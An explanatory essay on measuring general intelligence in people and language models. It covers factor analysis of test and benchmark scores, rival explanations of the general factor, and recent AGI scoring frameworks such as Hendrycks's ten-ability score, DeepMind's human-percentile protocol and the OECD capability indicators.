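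In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation measures the strength of this tendency. It is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. When every pair of tests in a set has a positive correlation, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the typical average correlation for people as 0.45 to 0.50.

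Spearman proposed that a single variable, the general factor or g, lies behind all these correlations. An invented example shows how to extract it. Suppose a large group of pupils takes four tests, with these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Rotating shapes | Recalling digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Rotating shapes | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
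| Recalling digits | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables that could have produced such a table. With one general factor, the model for each test is

score = loading × g + specific part

A test's loading is its correlation with g, and its specific part is whatever affects only that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to g, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

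Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with two other tests, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives the square of vocabulary's loading. With arithmetic and rotating shapes, this is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. Any other pair of tests gives the same answer, which suggests that one factor is enough for this table. In real data the answers agree only roughly. The loadings of the remaining tests are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

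Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance, or spread of scores, that g accounts for. The average share here is 57.5%. According to Ilić and Gignac, the figure for people is usually 40% to 50%.

Many AI researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that this method makes no allowance for the specific parts. It therefore gives a higher percentage, about 67% for the same four tests. Even four unrelated tests would give at least 25%. Percentages from different methods or different numbers of tests are not directly comparable.

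These percentages don't measure how able the test-takers are. If every pupil gained 20 marks on every test, the table would stay the same. A group of weak pupils can have as strong a general factor as a group of excellent ones.

In 1923, Boring remarked that intelligence is what the tests test, which he meant as a starting point to be extended as evidence came in. The general factor, g, extends it somewhat. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95, and notes that g predicts education, job performance and health. The tests therefore measure something that depends little on who wrote them, but the correlations don't show what it is.

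### Three explanations of the same correlations

Krakauer distinguishes between psychometric g, which is a statistical regularity, and psychological g, which is a single thing in the mind that causes the regularity. Few psychologists doubt psychometric g. They have at least three explanations for it, and only one involves psychological g.

Spearman thought g was a common cause, a kind of "mental energy" that every task draws on. Later versions of this idea identify g with the speed or efficiency of the brain, or with a particular network of brain regions.

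In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation of these correlations that doesn't require a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes of equal importance, and each test draws on a random 50. Two tests will share about 25 processes, half of the 50 that each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the average for real tests.

Mutualism, a theory Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, attributes the correlations to how abilities develop. Abilities start out separate, but growth in one aids growth in others. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes maths lessons easier to follow. Over the years, these effects raise the child's abilities together.

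All three explanations fit a table of correlations, but they differ on what should happen when someone improves at one skill. If g is a common cause, practising arithmetic should do little for vocabulary, because practice doesn't change g. If Thomson was right, practice should help with other tasks to the extent that they use the same processes. Under mutualism, the benefit should spread gradually to other abilities. Researchers therefore need experiments or repeated measurements over time to tell the explanations apart.

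### Broad and narrow abilities

Similar tests correlate with each other more strongly than one general factor predicts. For instance, two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly than a vocabulary test and a memory test. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, accounts for this with a hierarchy that has the general factor at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. A recent version has about 16 broad abilities. Ilić and Gignac describe the seven that researchers study most.

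| Broad ability | What it covers | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | Completing a pattern of shapes |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Understanding and using culturally important knowledge | Defining words |
| Short-term memory | Holding information for up to about a minute | Repeating a list of digits |
| Visual processing | Thinking with images and spatial relations | Rotating a shape mentally |
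| Quantitative knowledge | Knowing mathematical symbols and procedures | Arithmetic |
| Processing speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | Judging a briefly shown image |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | Answering questions about a passage |

The theory gives test designers a checklist of abilities, and researchers have since used it to score how close AI systems come to a well-educated adult. But the borders between broad abilities are partly a matter of convention. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which reading and writing, one broad ability, correlated at 0.91 with specialised knowledge, another. A correlation that high makes it hard to say whether the two are separate.

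### Rising scores without rising ability

By the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn had collected evidence from many countries that average scores on intelligence tests had been rising by roughly three IQ points a decade, a trend that became known as the Flynn effect. Dutch conscripts' average score on a test of abstract puzzles rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. If the scores are taken at face value, the average conscript of 1952 would have had an IQ of about 80 by the standards of 1982. Flynn did not believe that intelligence had risen so much, because the Netherlands would then have been full of geniuses. The gains were also uneven, large on abstract puzzles but small on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge.

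Psychologists check such cases for measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if people with the same level of the construct have the same expected score in both groups. Suppose the expected score in an older generation is 20 + 0.5 × ability, and average ability is 100, so the average score is 70. The next generation grows up with puzzle books, which add 10 marks for everyone, so the formula becomes 30 + 0.5 × ability. The average score rises to 80 with no change in ability. The correlations within each generation stay the same, so a factor analysis of either generation alone would not reveal the shift.

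In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues checked five intelligence tests for invariance across generations, using data from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. The tests were not invariant. Some had become easier for people of the same underlying ability, so researchers could not read the rise in scores simply as growth in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. Still, people had become better at certain kinds of problem, perhaps because of longer schooling.

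AI benchmarks have the same problem, but it develops much faster. If developers start training models on questions like those in a benchmark, newer models will score higher than older ones with the same underlying ability. Kearns notes that human abilities drift slowly, while the population of language models changes quickly and under competitive pressure. Comparing models across years therefore requires stronger evidence of invariance than comparing models released in the same month.

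Even invariance would not show that equal differences in score are equal differences in intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. A general factor extracted from AI benchmarks has the same problem, because its units come from the statistical model.

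### General factors in AI systems

The first factor analysis of language models found several abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling means predicting the next piece of a text, the task developers first train these models on.

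The results are uncertain because the analysis included only 29 models. The factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of how well such models fit the data, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis, with a method better suited to small samples, gave much the same three groups of tasks. The factors also correlated with each other, between 0.22 and 0.51, so there may be a general factor above them, as in the human hierarchy.

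Models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). This counts against the idea that a single ability raises all scores, since a change to a model can apparently improve one ability while harming another.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. All the correlations were positive and averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. But the statistical model they had planned, with four abilities, failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The statistical model that fitted had a general factor explaining 66% of the variance and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They reached it partly by adjusting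 it to the data, so it would be more convincing if it also fitted a fresh sample.

The most recent large analysis, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), used harder benchmarks. It covered 156 models and 10 benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding and other skills. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it of at least 0.77.

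| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66%, plus a smaller factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest of five factors has 72% of the variance that the factors explain |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First principal component with 90% |

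In every study, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, although the studies find different numbers of factors. This is good evidence that a model's score on one common benchmark helps to predict its scores on others. Gignac and E. T. Szodorai had already proposed using the term "artificial general intelligence" for a positive manifold in AI systems, at any level of ability, rather than for human-level performance. By that definition, even a collection of poor models could have general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" instead, because their tests were too narrow and might measure what models had learned more than how well they could reason.

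### What falls in "The Rise and Fall of G"

Krakauer's paper describes a fall in the share of variance in the first principal component, which Krakauer calls G. The share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% over the same time, although the paper's title could suggest that AI systems became less capable.

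Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. In the first period, developers mostly built larger models in the same way, but then they began to diverge, for instance by training models specially for code. This may be right, but seven models per period is a very small sample. In random data of that size, the first component explains more than 58% of the variance about one time in twenty, so the gap between noise and a perfect general factor is usually narrow. Saturation could also produce a fall, because small errors would then decide which model comes first, weakening correlations with other benchmarks.

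A further drop to 64% is based on only four models from late 2024 and 2025, tested on a slightly different set of benchmarks. Krakauer saw signs of a second factor in this group, separating models that reason at length from those that rely on recall, but acknowledged that four models are too few for a statistical test. No second factor was significant in any of the larger groups.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component and looked at what remained. Seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks were now negative, and the average was −0.24. He interpreted this as a trade-off between abilities, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, as they did here, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, so a model that is above expectation on one benchmark must be below it on others. This alone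 gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The average Krakauer found is therefore no evidence of a trade-off, although particular pairs of benchmarks might still show one.

### Models of different sizes and dates

A general factor in AI systems could come largely from differences in model size. If six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds were tested together on vocabulary and running speed, the two scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, even if no single ability underlies them. Language models vary far more in size than people do in age. The 29 models that Burnell and colleagues studied ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Size correlated with all three of their factors, most strongly with comprehension, at 0.70.

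Kearns tested this explanation on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as following logical arguments, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change places. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but what remains is about as strong as the average correlation between people's test scores.

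Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In a statistical model that included size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. However, Kearns had also changed the relationship between ability and score from a straight line to an S-shaped curve. With the curve but without size, the largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, so most of the change evidently came from the curve. The statistical model with size predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a rival method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

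The factor may be more than a proxy for model size. If larger models really are better at nearly everything, then size causes general improvement, and controlling for it removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. Similarly, age explains why older pupils know more, but their knowledge is still real. A correlation that disappears when size is controlled for is weak evidence for a single shared ability, though it remains useful for predicting what a larger model can do.

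Release date has a similar effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. It warns that a benchmark with results from both 2019 and 2025 will correlate highly with almost any other covering a similar period, because newer models score higher on all of them. Krakauer checked for this by subtracting the average improvement over time from each score. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive. Neither size nor date alone can explain the whole pattern, but none of these studies removed both at once.

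### Related models and shared training data

Factor analysis normally treats test-takers as independent, but many AI models are closely related. Of the 29 models in the study by Burnell and colleagues, nine were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight came from the company Cohere. Treating them as 29 separate cases makes the estimates look more certain than they are, and can make a peculiarity of one model family appear as a factor.

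To reduce duplication, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical results, then those with the same number of parameters and names that were too similar. This left 591 models. Larger samples, selected less strictly, gave very similar results, so plain duplicates are unlikely to have created the general factor. But two models with quite different names can still be modified versions of the same original, so the 591 models provide less evidence than 591 independent models would. Kearns's sample of 4,395 had a similar weakness, since the leaderboard it came from covered only 64 distinct designs.

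Shared training data is a harder problem. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. Correlations depend on differences between models, so text that all models learn from equally can't create them by itself. The differences arise when one developer collects more text or cleans it better. Its model may then improve at history, law and medicine at once, because the text covers all three. This resembles Thomson's explanation, with pieces of text in place of mental processes.

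Contamination could also make a model's scores rise together without any gain in ability, because a developer whose training data includes the questions from one public benchmark has probably included others. The role of training data remains largely untested. Ilić and Gignac did not have enough information about training data to test for contamination. Burnell and colleagues found almost no relationship between the amount of training text and any of their factors, but they knew the amount for only some of the models, and it varied little among them.

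### The choice of tests

A narrow set of tests can make a general factor look stronger than it is. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used came from one benchmark, MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Three of those nine, which combined questions on subjects such as ethics, health and marketing, correlated with each other at 0.98 or more. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

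Ilić and Gignac respond that human verbal tests, also fairly similar to each other, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They think part of the remaining gap exists because the AI tests are more reliable. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so luck affects its score less. When they considered only AI tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. That is still higher than in people, but the comparison is rough because the human and AI tests differ in content as well as length.

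A more direct check is to add a test unlike the others. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models several tests that psychologists use on people, including puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. In people, such puzzles are a classic measure of fluid reasoning and correlate strongly with g. In the models, scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with average performance on standard benchmarks. Guessing would solve 12.5% of the puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 28%, and Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, solved 49%.

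Ten models are too few to show that the true correlation is zero, and several scored so close to the guessing rate that their order was mostly luck. The models also date from 2025, so the results may have little bearing on current systems. Even so, a benchmark average would have poorly predicted which of these models could solve the puzzles. Human testers averaged 81% on the pictures and about 44% on a version made of letters and symbols, whereas the models generally did better with text. Tasks that are easy or closely related for people are not always so for models.

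Across the full set of tests, however, the same ten models' scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the benchmark average. The general factor remained when unfamiliar tests were added, though these tests revealed at least one ability that the usual benchmarks may miss. Epoch AI's data also point to a general factor. Benchmarks from the same category, such as two maths tests, had a median correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. The small difference suggests that the general factor extends well beyond any one subject, at least among the subjects that benchmark designers have chosen.

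### One ability or many separate efforts

A broader set of benchmarks can also show more differences between companies' models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind its capabilities index, which covers tasks from advanced mathematics to operating a computer and understanding video. The first component had positive weights on the benchmarks and explained about half the variance. This is much less than Krakauer's 90%, probably because the tests were more varied. The exact figure is uncertain because Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores.

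The second component was high for models that were good at long tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and difficult mathematics. Its five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". It was only borderline statistically significant, but it matched what Anthropic was known to be working on, so companies' priorities evidently affect the scores.

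Epoch AI compares two explanations of the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects every task, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The deep explanation is a version of Spearman's common cause, while the contingent one has no close counterpart in human psychology because nobody designs people to do well on a list of tests.

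Benchmark scores would look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since a company that concentrated on computer tasks did not automatically get a model that was exceptional at maths. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, because a single underlying ability would make much of that spending unnecessary. But specialised training might also improve other abilities, in which case the spending would also be consistent with the deep world.

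Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not trained for, and checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Developers can learn more than a table of correlations can show by training otherwise identical models with and without a particular kind of material and seeing which other scores change.

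The answer matters most for tasks that no benchmark covers. In a deep world, a rise on the general dimension is a reason to expect progress on those tasks too. In a contingent world, it mainly shows that developers have been improving the things people already test, and other tasks won't improve until someone works on them.

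## Scoring AI against lists of human abilities

Another way to measure general intelligence is to list the abilities that make up human thinking and score an AI system on each. The resulting profile can show that a system knows more than most adults but cannot remember yesterday's conversation. It could also help check claims that are otherwise hard to assess. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

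Several groups have drawn up lists of abilities in recent years. They disagree about which abilities to include and whether to add up the scores.

### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at thinking as a well-educated adult. Its "AGI score" covers ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of abilities that psychologists built from correlations among human test scores. Each ability counts for 10% of the score.

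Each ability includes narrower ones, which have sample questions. To test theory of mind, for example, a grader says that a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips and that Mary is taking it to the till, then asks whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. To test long-term memory storage, the grader might ask the system to summarise the ending of a draft novel it saw the day before.

| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
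|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, and half marks for induction. It got no marks for adaptation, which was measured by the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the player must work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback alone. Both models scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. Their three points for speed came from reading, writing and arithmetic, and they got none for tasks such as moving a mouse pointer.

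Tasks with images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process at all, account for 12 of the 30 points between the two models. Being able to process images and sound is progress, but it is debatable whether it is a gain in intelligence. A blind professor, for example, could lose up to ten points for visual processing. A total of 57% also does not mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, because nobody has established that the points measure equal amounts of ability.

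Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website in August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out. The framework has so far produced only one comparison, which isn't enough to show a trend.

This may be partly because grading takes work. The framework specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, so a grader tests a system by hand with the best material available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, and the framework will not go out of date when one benchmark saturates. But two graders could reach different totals for the same system. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

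### Whether strengths can make up for a zero

The AGI score is the simple average of the ten ability scores, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example and compare such a system to a person with amnesia. They warn that the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores with it.

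Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants the total itself to penalise such gaps. The proposal uses the generalised mean, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how much high scores can offset low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score.

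Applying these averages to GPT-5's published profile, and then changing only its score for memory storage, gives the following totals.

| Memory storage score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (published) | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% | 30% |

The ordinary average barely changes when a system gains memory. The geometric mean is too sensitive, jumping from 0% to 39% because of a single percentage point that a grader might easily have awarded or withheld. It also relies on a score of zero meaning that the ability is completely absent, but a system that fails every memory task may still have a little memory that the tasks were too hard to detect.

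Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, rather than zero, because the calculation replaces each zero score with one millionth. That substitute is arbitrary. Using one hundredth would have given about 39%, and one trillionth about 4%. To avoid relying on one value of p, Fourati averages M(p) over the range from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. This average is less sensitive to the substitute, but it still depends on the chosen range.

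As evidence for the new measure, Fourati compares its scores with benchmark results. GPT-5's 24% is closer than the ordinary average to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard version of BIG-Bench. This evidence is weak because it consists of two matches on different benchmarks, and a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the questions.

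The better argument is that abilities work together, so one weak ability can limit the whole. Fourati compares intelligence to an engineered system in this respect, and cites evidence that poor working memory holds back people's reasoning. The case of Henry Molaison supports both sides. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he still scored above average on an intelligence test. A geometric mean would have put him near zero, which seems wrong for someone who could reason and converse. But he needed care for the rest of his life, which an ordinary average would barely have reflected.

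#### Weights and repeated tests

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and to testing a system only once. Reynolds borrows from the philosophy of science the idea of a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a species, for instance, share many features because they interbreed and have common ancestors. In Reynolds's view, intelligence is a cluster of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold it together under stress, as when a tired person relies on knowledge to make up for a weaker working memory.

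It follows that abilities on which others depend should count for more. Reynolds proposes this weight for each ability:

weight = λ × g-share + (1 − λ) × dependence share

The g-share reflects how strongly the ability correlates with the general factor in people. The dependence share is a judgement about how much the other abilities rely on that ability. λ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and Reynolds suggests reporting how the total changes across that range, alongside the equal-weight score.

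The sample weights fit poorly with Reynolds's argument. Reynolds thinks a system that cannot retain anything lacks something essential to intelligence, and that slowness is a much smaller defect. Yet the sample gives memory storage only 7%, barely more than the 6% for speed, because it relies heavily on human correlations. These weights raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. In any weighted average, a zero on one ability can lower the total by no more than that ability's weight, so reweighting is a poor way to express the idea that some abilities are indispensable.

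Repeated testing is the more useful suggestion. If a model scores 70% on reasoning and 30% on similar problems a day later, a single test would record only the 70%. Reynolds proposes separate indices for whether the profile keeps its shape (the pattern of high and low scores) under changed conditions, whether the system retains what it was taught in an earlier session, and whether it corrects its own mistakes over several attempts. The index of shape uses the correlation r between the old and new profiles, averaged over several changes of conditions and rescaled as (1 + r)/2. It needs to appear beside the scores, because r would still be 1 if the system's score in every ability fell by half.

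### Comparing AI with a sample of people

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with an adult, but they set the standard for a score of 100% themselves. They say it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every ability on the list, which is a higher bar than having a college degree. Another approach is to give people and AI systems the same tasks and count how many of the people each system beats.

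Google DeepMind had already used this kind of comparison in *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework that rates a system's performance separately from its generality. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The framework classed the 2023 version of ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", the level below competent. It classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. It did not include tests for placing new systems on these levels.

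Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose how DeepMind could build one. Ryan Burnell had earlier led the factor analysis of 29 language models, and Shane Legg, who helped devise the universal intelligence formula, is a co-author. Their list has ten faculties:

- Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.
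- Two combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

Speed is not one of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it alongside each of them.

The protocol has three stages. First, researchers give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and at different levels of difficulty. The tasks should be kept private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, researchers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, with a margin of uncertainty.

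#### What a percentile means

Percentiles are easy to understand, but they only show rank. If human scores follow a bell curve, the difference in score between the 89th and 99th percentiles is more than four times as large as the difference between the 50th and 60th. Percentiles also stop being informative once a system outperforms everyone in the sample.

The choice of people to compare against matters just as much. *Levels of AGI* compared systems with adults who have the relevant skill. The new protocol's comparison group for medical knowledge would be mostly people with no medical training, so a system could outscore 90% of them and still score lower than a nurse.

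Few people would score above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would do so. If each pair correlated at 0.5, close to the usual figure for human tests, and the scores followed bell curves, about one in 11 would. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle in some real situations, but by that standard the same is true of most people. Their profile is a fair way to find a system's gaps, but scoring below the median on one faculty does not show that a system is less general than a typical human.

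#### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues want to test a complete AI system, including its built-in tools, because customers use the whole system and outsiders often cannot separate its parts. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They describe long context windows, which let a model reread a lot of earlier text, as a workaround that disguises the lack of long-term memory, and they say the same of search tools that look up facts the model cannot reliably recall.

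Because of this disagreement, a system that saves notes and rereads them the next day might do well on DeepMind's memory tasks but score zero for memory storage with a grader who disallows the notes. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed that a model's performance can depend heavily on whether it keeps its earlier reasoning.

Each approach is defensible for a different purpose. A company choosing an assistant cares whether the assistant remembers instructions, not how it does so, while a researcher looking for flaws in a model's design needs to know what the model can do unaided. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that tools can defeat the purpose of a test. If a system may search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches and reveals little about its memory.

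#### What the contest produced

Burnell and colleagues published profiles of imaginary systems because many of the tests did not exist yet. Google DeepMind therefore held a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to get tests made. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the contest in March 2026. It offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the faculties with the largest gaps in testing. According to one entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the contest was held because general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a good score may reflect familiarity with the training data.

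*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. In one of its games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them later. Partway through, the goal changes. A small model, Claude Haiku, realised that its farm could no longer be ready in time and called the decision to build it a mistake, but kept building. In another game, modelled on Pokémon battles, Qwen3-30B found the best match-up on its third turn but then wasted turns rechecking the worse ones.

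These failures resemble poor planning and inflexibility in people, and the games make them easy to see. But the human comparison used only five testers, who all found the battle games easy, whereas the protocol calls for a large, representative sample. The winner also concedes that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real work and has not been shown to give stable results when prompts are reworded. The contest produced new test material, but turning it into a human-referenced profile will require much larger studies.

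### Ratings by expert judgement

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators cover robots as well as software and are intended for policymakers who cannot interpret benchmark results. They consist of nine scales, each corresponding to a human ability and divided into five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, and level 5 requires every aspect of the human ability.

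The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales, and that 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. AI is rated at the highest level at which its performance is robust and reliable. Where benchmarks or competitions exist, the experts consider what the results establish. Where there are none, as with much of creativity and social interaction, they make estimates from the available evidence.

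Using expert judgment lets the OECD rate abilities that nobody has found a good way to test, and discount benchmark scores that overstate an AI's ability. It also makes the ratings hard to check, because an expert's estimate can't be repeated the way a benchmark test can. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, an inconsistency the OECD intends to fix.

The ratings date from November 2024:

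- Level 3: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory.
- Level 2: problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence.

CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that models such as GPT-4o reached level 3 for language because they handled several kinds of input and showed an advanced grasp of meaning. Hallucinations and a limited ability to keep learning kept them from level 4.

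The levels form an ordinal scale, so an average of the nine ratings would have no clear meaning. The ratings also describe the state of the art across all AI, which may combine the strengths of several systems. The OECD suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for AGI. Nine specialised systems could together meet that benchmark without any of them being general. AGI Society makes a similar point about a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution within days of the claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

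The OECD planned to update the ratings in early 2026 and to start a monthly survey of experts that year, but the November 2024 ratings appear to be the only ones so far. The similarly named OECD.AI Index, published in February 2026, measures countries' AI capabilities and does not update these ratings. The 2024 ratings predate every model in the GPT-5 and GPT-6 series, so they are now a historical record. Even rough ratings, if made twice a year, would be more useful for tracking progress than a more polished scale that experts apply once.

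### Rating what each question demands

All these frameworks start with a list of abilities and then look for tests of each one, but most questions require several abilities at once. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead rate what each question demands.

They wrote 18 scales for demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each starts at 0, for no demand, and rises to 5 or more. A question about how long a drug stays in the blood might rate 3 for quantitative reasoning, 4 for scientific knowledge and 0 for understanding other people. A language model applies the scales, so rating thousands of questions from existing benchmarks takes little human work.

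The researchers determine a model's ability on one scale from how its success rate falls as the demand rises. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 15% at level 4, its ability is 3, the level at which it has an even chance of success. Item response theory uses a similar convention but infers difficulty from test-takers' answers. The researchers instead derive difficulty from the content of the question, so they know it before anyone attempts an answer.

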